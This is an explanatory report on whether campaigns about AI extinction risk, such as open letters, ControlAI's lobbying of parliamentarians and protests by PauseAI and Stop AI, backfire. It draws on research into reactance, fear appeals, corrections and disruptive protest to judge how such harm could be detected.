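# When AI risk advocacy backfires and how to detect it early

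## What does it mean for AI risk advocacy to backfire?

AI risk advocacy is organised effort to get the public, governments or companies to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Advocates worry most about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at most mental tasks, because nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under human control. Many of them think it could cause human extinction. Their proposals range from safety tests to a permanent ban, and their methods range from private briefings for lawmakers to hunger strikes outside company offices. Some of this work may backfire, meaning that it leaves the advocates' goal further from being achieved than it would have been otherwise. Judging whether this has happened requires knowing what the advocates want and what would have happened without their work.

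### Insiders and campaigners

For most of its history, the AI safety movement worked from inside institutions. According to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, its members took safety research jobs at AI companies, government posts close to legislation, or positions at think tanks that lobby for caution. They could point to results, including parts of the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. Insiders also had a reason to avoid street protest. *Inside the AI resistance* (UnHerd, 2026) reports that they worried about whether people would take them seriously, in other words, that protest could backfire.

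Two open letters brought AI risk to a wide public in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023). In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

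Both organisations still rely on statements signed by eminent people. In October 2025 the institute launched a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck among the first to sign, so the organisers were plainly trying to keep the support of both American parties. The centre's latest statement, in November 2026, attacked Anthropic for taking severe risks, a day before the company first sold shares to the public. Over 1,000 people had signed it within a week, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

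ControlAI, which started in 2023 as an offshoot of an AI startup, also tries to persuade people in power, but with a blunt message about extinction. Its staff write to lawmakers cold, ask for a meeting, and then ask for a signature. By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster, after a little over 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a comparison with other British campaigns. ControlAI (2026) reported briefing 279 lawmakers across several countries by March. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, with criminal penalties for developing superintelligence. Bills like this, which individual members bring without government support, very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

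PauseAI is the main grassroots group. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023, and it now has chapters in more than 15 countries. Its members want governments to agree a treaty that halts development of the most capable general-purpose systems worldwide until people know how to build them safely. PauseAI expects that almost all AI now in use would stay legal. Its members hold lawful protests, write to politicians and recruit. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an essay by two of the group's organisers, da Rui and Fournes, makes the best case for doing this in public. A member of the European Parliament told them that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. In their view, a movement supplies the voters who make it safe for a politician to accept the insiders' argument. Some insiders doubt that a mass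 movement would stay on message.

Stop AI broke with PauseAI over tactics. According to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 because PauseAI's leaders would not let them organise illegal actions. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and gone to jail for it. In its published proposal, Stop AI asks governments to permanently ban any AI that is generally smarter than humans, and to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The group plans to draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research on campaigns to overthrow governments, and it promises never to turn violent.

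Public advocacy on AI risk has grown quickly. In June 2025, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written by researchers at Social Change Lab and published in Waging Nonviolence, argued that no movement existed. By October 2026, demonstrators were rallying outside OpenAI as part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on AI development (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026). On 2 December 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic (Pho, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, 2026). With more people taking more conspicuous action in the movement's name, the question of whether advocacy does harm is more pressing than it was when advocacy meant briefing papers.

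### Worse off than what?

Backfire is defined relative to a goal. These groups make different demands, so it is fairest to judge them by the aim they share, a lower risk of catastrophe. A group's own demand is a poor substitute. Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", and PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI, expects most of its good effect to come from making more moderate safety measures possible. A group might therefore help without ever winning its demand, or do damage while gaining members every year. Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly, so researchers have to use stand-ins such as support for a bill, votes, lobbying money or the pace of AI development.

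The definition also refers to the counterfactual, a world in which the campaign did not happen. Nobody ever observes that world, so the best available substitute is a comparison.

Suppose that 60% of people in a city support an AI safety bill. Activists stage a protest there, and a month later support stands at 57%. A newspaper would probably report a backlash. Now suppose that in a comparable city with no protest, support also began at 60% and fell to 55%, perhaps because the bill's opponents advertised in both places. Support changed by −3 points where the protest took place and by −5 points where it did not. The estimated effect of the protest is the first change minus the second:

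(57 − 60) − (55 − 60) = −3 + 5 = +2

Support fell to 57% in the city with the protest and to 55% in the second city, which had none, so the protest may have helped by 2 points. If support in the second city had fallen only to 59%, the protest would seem to have done 2 points of harm.

The 2-point estimate is right only if opinion in the two cities would have changed by the same amount without the protest, and if news of the protest did not change minds in the second city. Polls are also noisy. If each of the four figures came from a separate random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error on the estimate would be about 6 points either way, so the result would be compatible with modest harm as well as modest help.

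Outside events can hide the harm a campaign does, as well as create the appearance of harm. On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, and the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Any group that launched a campaign that week would have seen attention rise whatever it did, so even a clumsy campaign would have looked successful in a before-and-after poll.

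### Three things that look like backfire

Failure is the most common outcome mistaken for backfire. No AI company paused after the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) describes the letter as a call that "Silicon Valley did not heed". The institute credits the letter with starting the worldwide conversation about AI risk. Even if we discount that as self-praise, the letter has not backfired, because an ignored demand leaves the cause where it was. To show a backfire, a critic would have to find something that got worse because of the letter.

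People can dislike activists and still move towards their position, so dislike alone doesn't show that advocacy has backfired. Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major British roads to demand better home insulation, was unpopular. But Social Change Lab's research credits its protests with a large rise in attention to insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes, as Transformer recounts. The example is only suggestive, because British energy bills were rising steeply in the same period, which gave politicians another reason to act on insulation. It is hard to know what would have happened without the protests.

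Some opposition would have arisen without any advocacy. In August 2025, a network of political action committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those who do not. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Industries that expect regulation tend to spend money on politics, and the AI industry had a great deal at stake whether or not anyone protested. The network's funding counts as backfire only to the extent that advocacy made it larger or brought it sooner.

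"Crowding out" is a borderline case because whether it counts as backfire depends on what would have happened without the campaign. Da Rui and Fournes list it among the ways PauseAI could fail, because the group might absorb money and attention that would do more good elsewhere. They concede that this is hard to observe. If the donors would otherwise have paid for something better, the campaign has left the cause worse off and so has backfired, even though it offended nobody, but if they would have kept their money, it has not.

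### Four channels of harm

Advocacy can damage its own cause through at least four channels, which differ in who reacts and how soon.

In the first kind of backfire, people resist the advocacy they encounter, whether it is a warning, an advertisement or a protest that holds up their traffic. They may feel that someone is trying to take a choice away from them and become more determined to keep it, which psychologists call reactance. Or they may decide that the advocates are cranks who hate technology. These reactions appear within minutes or days, so an experimenter can detect them with a single survey. How long they last is less clear; da Rui and Fournes think that a reputation for hating technology could be reversed, but slowly.

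In the second channel, the damage falls on allied groups, because some journalists, lawmakers, donors and members of the public do not distinguish one AI safety organisation from another. The damage can come within a day of a scandal or build up over months. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, argues that a popular movement ties reasonable organisations to protesters whom others see as crackpots. After the attack on OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in 2026, PauseAI, a lawful group, faced questions along with Stop AI, as the headline of Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) suggests. Organisations know the danger and act to avoid it. The Center for AI Safety hired the podcaster John Sherman in 2025 to lead its public engagement, but parted with him soon afterwards when it came out that he had once called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk. A radical flank, the part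 of a movement with the most extreme tactics or demands, can also help its allies. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says it sometimes draws so much attention to an issue that every group in the movement benefits.

Opponents may also organise in response, which scholars of social movements call counter-mobilization. This third channel runs through companies, investors and politicians whose interests the advocates threaten. They need months or years to raise money, hire staff and wait for an election or a bill, but what they build can outlast the campaign that provoked it. The failure modes that da Rui and Fournes list for PauseAI include no such reaction, although elsewhere in the essay they treat industry lobbying as one of the main obstacles to a pause. They seem to think the lobbying would exist with or without PauseAI, which may be right but is an assumption.

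The fourth channel is that warnings lead others to build AI faster. Anyone who warns that AI could end human control also implies that it will be immensely powerful. A minister, an investor or a general may believe that AI will be powerful, doubt that it could end human control, and conclude that their own side must build it before its rivals do. This would speed up the capability race, the competition between companies or states to build more powerful AI first. The effect would take years to show in budgets, data centres and national programmes, and by then many other causes would have affected them too. PauseAI does worry about this channel. Da Rui and Fournes say that an early sign would be people quoting PauseAI's own materials to justify the race.

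### Gains in one channel, losses in another

Different people react in each of the four channels, so advocacy can help in one and backfire in another. A hunger strike might move a passer-by but embarrass a lobbyist who is about to meet a senator. A voter and a defence planner might both understand and believe a warning about extinction, but the voter might then support regulation while the planner supports a bigger national AI programme.

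Success in one channel can even cause a loss in another. Companies have little reason to spend money against a group that nobody listens to. ControlAI's British bill has almost no chance of passing, so it threatens no one's business. If the government adopted it, ControlAI's success in persuading parliamentarians would also have given the AI industry its strongest motive to organise in Britain. A hostile reaction alone is therefore weak evidence of backfire, because successful advocacy can also provoke one.

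To find the net effect, one would have to add up the effects of all the channels, which are measured in different units. Nobody knows how to convert between 2 points of public support, $100 million in campaign spending and a three-month acceleration in AI development. A rough judgement is sometimes possible. Two extra points of support for a bill are worth little if they provoke the spending that defeats it, but a good deal if that money was coming anyway. Timing makes the sum harder still, because an advocate can measure the audience's reaction cheaply within a week, while the reactions of industry and rival states take years to appear and are much harder to trace to any one campaign. A group that tests only its slogans could keep getting good results for a long time while its campaigns were backfiring with industry or rival states.

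## Do warnings and demands make people resist the message?

Forceful messages annoy people, and the annoyance can cost a campaign goodwill. They much more rarely push opinions in the opposite direction.

### How reactance works

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. According to *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, a handbook chapter on the theory, Brehm assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things, and that they often want a freedom back when something threatens or removes it.

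Suppose a man who drives to work sees a poster telling him to leave his car at home. He has always assumed that how he travels is up to him, and the poster seems to put pressure on that choice, so he gets angry and thinks of reasons why the poster is wrong. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues, 2025) explains that he can then try to restore his freedom directly, by driving anyway, or indirectly, by dismissing the message or disparaging whoever sent it. Disparaging the sender is probably the more worrying reaction for advocates, since people who have dismissed an organisation may ignore its next message too.

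Brehm thought researchers could not measure reactance directly. Dillard and Shen (2005) made it measurable by treating it as a mixture of anger and critical thoughts. Researchers who use their method first ask whether people felt any threat, with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me". *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* lists these statements in full. Participants then rate how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry they feel. To measure critical thoughts, researchers either ask how negative people's thoughts were or have them write the thoughts down and count the hostile ones. Some scholars preferred to define reactance as anger alone or as counter-argument alone. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* reports that Rains compared the definitions in a meta-analysis of 20 earlier studies and found the most support for the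 mixture.

Forceful wording does provoke this reaction. In *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, the correlation between forceful wording and reactance was 0.20, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Anger and critical thoughts in turn went with less persuasion, at −0.23 and −0.18. If wording affected persuasion only by provoking reactance, its effect would be roughly the product of the two steps:

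0.20 × (−0.20) = −0.04

Wording would then explain less than 0.2% of the variation in how persuaded people were. Even that may be an overestimate, because people who already disagree with a message are more likely to get angry at it. But this figure is an average, and results vary. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found that results differed widely between studies.

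People also resist messages for reasons that have little to do with freedom. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* adds two such reasons, reluctance to change and concern about deception. Someone who suspects that talk of extinction is marketing for AI companies is concerned about deception, and gentler wording would not address that concern.

### The rise and fall of the "backfire effect"

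For some years, political scientists appeared to have found that correcting a false claim could not only annoy people but strengthen their belief in it. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave students mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and added a correction to some of the copies. In one experiment, the claim was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Of the conservatives who read only the claim, 34% thought Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the invasion. Of those who also read the correction, 64% thought Iraq had them, according to a Washington Post report that Nyhan quotes in *Corrections research in Washington Post*.

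The finding became famous, and journalists stretched it into a general law that facts make people more stubborn, but the evidence was always too thin to support that. Nyhan (2021) points out in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that the effect appeared in only two of the five experiments, all run in 2005 and 2006 on undergraduates at one Catholic university.

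Larger tests mostly failed to find a backfire effect. An early version of a study by Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 36 topics with 8,100 people and found backfire on only one, which was again Iraqi weapons (Poynter, 2016). *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) covered five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and no correction reliably triggered backfire. Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter in another study, in which correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported. Nyhan now considers backfire extremely rare.

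These studies tested factual beliefs, whereas advocates usually want to change opinions about policy. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, come closer to testing that. In each of three experiments, they first asked people's views, then randomly assigned them evidence or arguments, and analyzed supporters and opponents separately.

The gun control experiment seems the hardest test of the three. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, when the subject was heated. Participants saw invented research showing that gun laws did or did not save lives, or saw no research. Most effects were close to zero. The clearest effect went against the backfire theory, as evidence that stricter laws fail cut support by about 8 percentage points among people who favoured them.

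In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 people watched videos for or against an increase. Opponents who watched two videos in favour moved 0.77 points on a seven-point scale towards supporting an increase. In the third experiment, 686 people read invented studies on whether the death penalty deters crime, and both supporters and opponents shifted their beliefs about deterrence in the direction of the evidence. (The participant numbers come from the later *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which left the conclusions unchanged.) Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the information. The exception was a shift of 0.04 on a gun control scale, smaller than its margin of error.

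Guess and Coppock caution that this doesn't rule out backlash among a minority. If 80 people in a hundred move one point towards a proposal and 20 move one point away, the average still rises by 0.6 points, and the experiment looks like a success. The backlash would matter a good deal if those 20 were the ones who wrote to their senators. Guess and Coppock also note that reading a description of research is calmer than a real political quarrel, and leave open whether evidence backfires where the two sides routinely insult each other.

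### Accepting the argument, disliking the messenger

A message can provoke reactance and still persuade. Some researchers reported that telling climate sceptics about the scientific consensus made them feel reactance, which lowered their support for climate policy. This was an indirect effect, meaning the part of a message's influence that passes through one reaction. The same message may persuade in other ways, so campaigners should judge it by its total effect.

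In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. Consensus messages moved attitudes towards concern by a small amount, 0.09 standard deviations. The estimate was 0.11 for liberals and 0.06 for conservatives, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Conservatives may well have resented the messages, but on average they didn't become less concerned. With only 20 samples, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference between the groups, but even a real difference would be backfire only if the conservatives' figure fell below zero.

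People can also accept a fact without changing their opinion. Nyhan describes experiments in which partisans accepted new information but assigned the blame for it to suit their politics. A reader might likewise accept that many experts fear AI and still conclude that government is the wrong body to deal with it. Gains in accurate belief also fade. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Annoyance may fade just as fast, but it is hard to tell because researchers usually measure it right after the message.

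One of the better-supported cases of backfire concerns people's intentions rather than their opinions. Guess and Coppock cite a 2014 experiment by Nyhan, Reifler and others in which correcting myths about vaccines made people who were already averse to vaccination less willing to vaccinate. Nyhan and Reifler found the same pattern in 2015.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured the damage that political outreach does to the messenger. In February and March 2026, 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom each named a political issue that mattered to them. They then read about being contacted by a campaign that took the other side. A human campaigner or an AI chatbot either offered information or tried to change their mind. The figures below are average changes on seven-point scales.

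| Outcome | Persuading rather than informing, US | UK | Chatbot rather than human, US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability of the approach | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Intention to avoid such campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 | −0.23 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

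An open attempt to persuade raised people's sense of threat far more than a chatbot did, but the chatbot did more harm to the organisation's reputation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people dislike the chatbot mainly because they think a machine shouldn't do this job. Using a chatbot had no detectable effect on people's willingness to take part in the conversation, so a campaign that counted only conversations would miss the damage to its reputation.

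The researchers had predicted that the penalty for a chatbot that tried to persuade people would be larger than the separate penalties for persuading and for using a chatbot added together. In the US it equalled their sum. In Britain the two penalties partly overlapped, so the chatbot did the most relative damage where it only offered information, which is where a cautious organisation would be most tempted to use one.

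Participants who already saw AI as risky marked the organisation down more heavily for using a chatbot, and these are the people AI risk groups most need. The experiment can't show how much this would hurt those groups, because participants judged a description of a campaign they disagreed with, and supporters may be more forgiving. The persuasive version also described the campaigner as using "persuasion techniques", which makes ordinary advocacy sound somewhat sinister and may have inflated the effect.

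### Fear, and something to do about it

Warnings of extinction are fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to make people act. Researchers have argued about them since at least 1953, when Janis and Feshbach identified several ways anxious audiences defend themselves. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, they stop paying attention, become hostile to the communicator, or play down the threat. Institutions still disagree about fear appeals. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*.

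The extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* describes as one of the most widely applied theories in the field, explains why a warning can either persuade people or make them resist. Frightened people can deal with the danger by doing what the message recommends, or deal with their fear by rejecting the message, in which case reactance takes over. Which they do depends largely on whether they think that the recommended action would work and that they could carry it out. If a warning offers no feasible action, people can only deal with their fear.

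A meta-analysis of 127 papers by Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) found that fear appeals generally worked, that they worked better when they assured people that they could take the recommended action, and that they did not backfire in any identifiable circumstances. However, most studies of this kind measure what people think and intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies recorded what people did. That study found no difference in tetanus vaccine uptake between people who saw a frightening flipchart and people who saw a plain one.

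Health messages can recommend actions that protect the person who takes them, such as vaccination, but one letter to a senator does almost nothing by itself to prevent an AI catastrophe. Letters work only if many people send them, so the audience has to believe both that the threat is real and that the campaign can succeed. ControlAI's requests for lawmakers' signatures fit the model well, because signing is easy and a lawmaker has more influence than most people. A video that ends with everyone on Earth dying and doesn't include a request fits the model poorly.

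### Which messages carry the most risk

Most of this evidence comes from health and climate messages, so it is a weaker guide than direct tests of AI risk messages, but it suggests that advocates should worry more about commands than about bad news. *Message effects on psychological reactance* found no measurable difference in reactance between messages that stressed what people stood to gain and those that stressed what they stood to lose. Forceful language, however, increased reactance. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) gives "must", "have to", exclamation marks and explicit statements that people have no choice as typical examples. Milder versions use words such as "could" and "consider". The number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so deleting one "must" out of three may not help much.

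Images can also affect how threatening people find a message. Bünzli and colleagues showed 240 Swiss adults pairs of advertisements for public transport that differed only in the image. On a five-point scale of perceived threat, an image that set a bad choice beside a good one scored 0.77 higher than an image of the good choice alone, an angry face scored 0.55 higher than a happy one, and a person photographed from below scored 0.25 higher than the same person at eye level. A second experiment with 259 people supported the pattern. Both experiments relied on people's own ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were, which are a poor measure of whether the advertisements changed their minds. Conservatives in the Swiss experiment felt more threatened than liberals by every advertisement, by 0.74 points on average, and the calmer images did not narrow the gap. A campaign that wants support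 from both sides may gain more from a trusted conservative speaker than from a calmer image, although the experiment did not test speakers.

The demand itself probably carries the largest risk, because reactance occurs when people feel that a freedom is threatened. A rule that binds a handful of AI companies takes nothing away from most voters, and PauseAI intends its treaty to be such a rule. Stop AI's ban would also cover existing models, taking away tools that people in its audience use every day. Careful wording can't hide that loss, so Stop AI should expect more reactance than PauseAI, even from people who share its fears.

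## Does disruptive protest turn the public against a cause?

Disruptive protest usually reduces support for the protesters and makes their issue more salient, meaning more prominent in people's minds. The evidence on whether it changes support for their policy is mixed. Researchers measure these effects separately because a driver stuck behind a road blockade may come to dislike the protesters and think more about their issue without changing their opinion of the policy. Policy support matters most for judging backfire, because an unpopular group can still advance its cause.

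### The activist's dilemma

The best-known evidence that disruptive protest can harm a cause comes from *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020). The paper reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Participants read about a movement, such as animal rights, Black Lives Matter, or opposition to abortion or Donald Trump, whose members used more or less extreme tactics, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. Tactics counted as extreme if people saw them as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both.

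In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics. In five of the six, they also supported its central cause less, which is closer to backfire than mere dislike of the activists.

The researchers attribute the loss of support to weaker identification, meaning how far a person feels similar to, or part of, a movement. Someone who reads about a blocked highway may judge the blockade immoral, feel less emotional connection to the activists, stop seeing them as people like herself, and therefore withdraw her support. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that support falls, because the researchers randomly assigned which tactics people learned about but could not assign how strongly people identified with the movement. Something else could have lowered both identification and support.

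Disruptive protesters also lost support among their natural allies. Nittle (2021) recounts in a Stanford article that liberals lost some support for anti-Trump protesters who had caused a traffic jam to stop his supporters reaching a campaign event. Conservatives reacted similarly to anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. *How does activism affect the climate debate?* (2024), a podcast summary from Brookings, a think tank, claims instead that climate protests such as throwing soup at a painting don't put off people who already sympathise. Both could be right, since throwing soup at a painting doesn't stop people getting where they want to go.

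Protest tactics that win attention and put pressure on institutions also tend to lose public support, a trade-off Feinberg and colleagues call the activist's dilemma. They surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics. These activists generally expected such tactics to increase popular support, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether a protest is doing harm.

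Nittle adds that extreme protest is unlikely to change opinion on a question people have argued about for decades, such as abortion. Most voters have only recently heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, so their opinions on it are probably easier to change, in either direction.

### Attention changes the sum

In notes titled *Feinberg et al., 2020*, Ozden objects that these experiments hold attention constant. Every participant learns about a protest, whether moderate or extreme, but in real life few people hear about moderate protests.

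Suppose a lawful march reaches 10,000 newspaper readers and wins over 3 in every 100, a gain of 300 supporters. A blockade on the same issue reaches a million readers and wins over only 1 in 100, but that is a gain of 10,000. If the blockade had instead put off 1 reader in 100, the cause would have lost 10,000 supporters. Ozden's objection therefore helps the defenders of disruption only if the effect on each reader is positive. To find that out, researchers have to compare people who read about a protest with people who read about none.

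Ozden is right about the coverage. Just Stop Oil, a small British group, disrupted traffic, museums and sporting events from 2022 to 2025 to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, counted how often British newspapers mentioned the group. In April 2023 the climate group Extinction Rebellion held a London march hundreds of times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but Just Stop Oil still got more coverage that month.

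### A trial with real news articles

Ben Kenward, Clara Vandeweerdt and colleagues report preliminary results from Britain in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. They collected every mainstream news article about a disruptive environmental protest from the two years to October 2025. They then picked 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen, and used AI to shorten the long ones. They compared the attitudes of 2,573 people who each read one article with those of 649 people who read none.

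The readers were more likely to name the environment among the country's top problems and to support three environmental policies, including ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035. But they were less likely to see themselves as environmentalists. Their concern about climate change and their intentions to act did not measurably change.

The size of these effects is less certain because the researchers give percentages without saying whether they mean percentage points or relative changes. A 13% increase from a baseline of 13% could mean a rise to 26% or to 14.7%. The table shows both readings, with a simple margin of error based on the sizes of the two groups.

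| Outcome | Read no article | Reported change | Read an article, if points | Read an article, if relative | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top problem | 13% | +13% | 26% | 14.7% | about 3 points |
| Supported the policies, on average | 47% | +3% | 50% | 48.4% | about 4 points |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | −5% | 49% | 51.3% | about 4 points |

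For salience, if the change is in points, the margin is:

1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 649 + 0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 2,573) ≈ 0.03, or 3 points

Kenward and Vandeweerdt report that all three changes fall outside the margin of error. A relative rise of 13% would be only 1.7 points, well within that margin, so they probably mean percentage points. But even a 3-point gain in policy support is within the margin for a simple comparison of two percentages, so that result must rest on a more precise analysis. It is the least certain of the three.

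Kenward and Vandeweerdt lean towards thinking the protests did more good than harm, because they value policy support above environmentalist identity. Of the twelve colleagues in the field they asked, six agreed, one thought identity mattered more and five found the question too uncertain to call. The researchers also suspect that some readers who rejected the label "environmentalist" meant only that they were unlike the activists in the article. Still, the people whose identification as environmentalists fell most gained least in policy support, as the activist's dilemma would predict.

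One article has a small effect, and Kenward and Vandeweerdt don't know whether such effects accumulate or fade, or what video news or social media would add. Over the same period, British attitudes to the environment moved away from what the protesters wanted, so any help from the protests was not enough to offset other influences.

An earlier study by Vandeweerdt found a backlash on policy. According to the University of Copenhagen's *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (2025), she showed people a news article about either a motorway blockade in Denmark or an interrupted snooker match in Britain. Readers were 10 to 19 percent more likely than other participants to name climate change as a major issue, and their general concern about it stayed the same. But they became less favourable to the activists' demands. Danes who read about a blockade against new motorways became more likely to support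 new motorways.

The two studies probably found different results because they asked about different policies. The Danish study asked about motorways, the subject of the blockade, whereas the later trial asked every reader about the same three policies, whatever the protesters in the article wanted. If so, disruption mainly reduces support for the protesters' specific demand, and it is riskier for a group campaigning for a particular law than for one trying to raise general concern. Vandeweerdt considers the backlash much smaller than the gain in attention.

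### Votes after protests and riots

All these experiments record what people think just after reading. Votes are a tougher test, but nobody assigns protests to towns at random, so researchers need another fair comparison.

The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States and the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, by which time the Democrats had become the party of civil rights. He compared changes in the Democratic vote in counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before an election with changes in similar counties that did not, counting only protests with at least ten participants or arrests. In counties that were at least 90% white, nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share by about 1.6 percentage points, and violent protest lowered it by between 2.2 and 5.4.

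Violence may have broken out in places where white voters were already leaving the Democrats, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate its effect. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests across the country. Rain keeps people off the streets, but rain in one week of April has no obvious way of changing a vote in November except by preventing unrest. It therefore worked somewhat like a lottery that gave some counties more unrest than others. Using this method, Wasow estimated that the unrest cut the Democratic vote in very white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. As a check, Wasow also tested rain before the assassination and rain later in April, when there was little unrest, and found no detectable link to the vote in either case.

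The direction of the effect is better established than its size, since a simpler comparison of the same unrest gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Wasow simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the unrest, using an effect of about 2 points. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. Wasow assumed that every vote Humphrey lost because of the unrest went to Nixon, which makes the unrest look more decisive.

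Ryan Enos, another political scientist, urges caution about applying these findings today. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he points out that the riots came near the peak of twentieth-century racial tension and were far more destructive than recent unrest.

Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019) found a gain after the Los Angeles riot of 1992, which began when a jury acquitted four police officers who had beaten a Black man, Rodney King. Californians voted in a primary election about a month later. Officials had set the date long before, so it was an accident that the vote came so soon after the riot. The ballot included a measure to fund public schools, which voters associated with the needs of Black neighbourhoods, and one to fund universities, which they did not. Both kinds of measure had also been on the ballot in June 1990. The researchers took the change in support for schools and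 subtracted the change in support for universities:

(schools 1992 − schools 1990) − (universities 1992 − universities 1990) = +4.9 points

That figure is for the Los Angeles basin, the area around the riot. Support rose by 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters, and it rose more in precincts closer to where the riot began. In California as a whole, support fell by 0.4 points. In Los Angeles County, which is larger than the basin, it rose by only 0.3. If the two local figures are comparable, support must have fallen somewhat in the rest of the county.

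The riot seems to have worked more by bringing out new voters than by changing people's opinions. *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), the researchers' own account for general readers, describes a surge in voter registration straight after the riot, especially among Black residents, most of whom registered as Democrats. Surveys of 426 Black residents before and after the riot found no change in their support for education spending.

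These results are less contradictory than they look. Wasow's estimates come from very white counties, some of them about 160 kilometres from any unrest, while the Los Angeles voters lived within about 30 kilometres of the riot and many shared the rioters' grievances. The two groups also voted on different things. *How urban riots influence political behavior*, a study of the 2011 London riots, points out that people can change their minds on an issue without changing their choice of candidate. A riot could therefore increase support for school funding nearby and still lose a presidential candidate votes farther away.

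### When the tactics become the story

Few of the voters Wasow studied can have seen a protest themselves, and he argues that protests influenced them through newspaper coverage. Peaceful protests led to headlines about civil rights, even when the police responded with violence, but violence by protesters led to headlines about riots. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by mid-1963. In August 1967, after several summers of unrest, 41% named crime and disorder.

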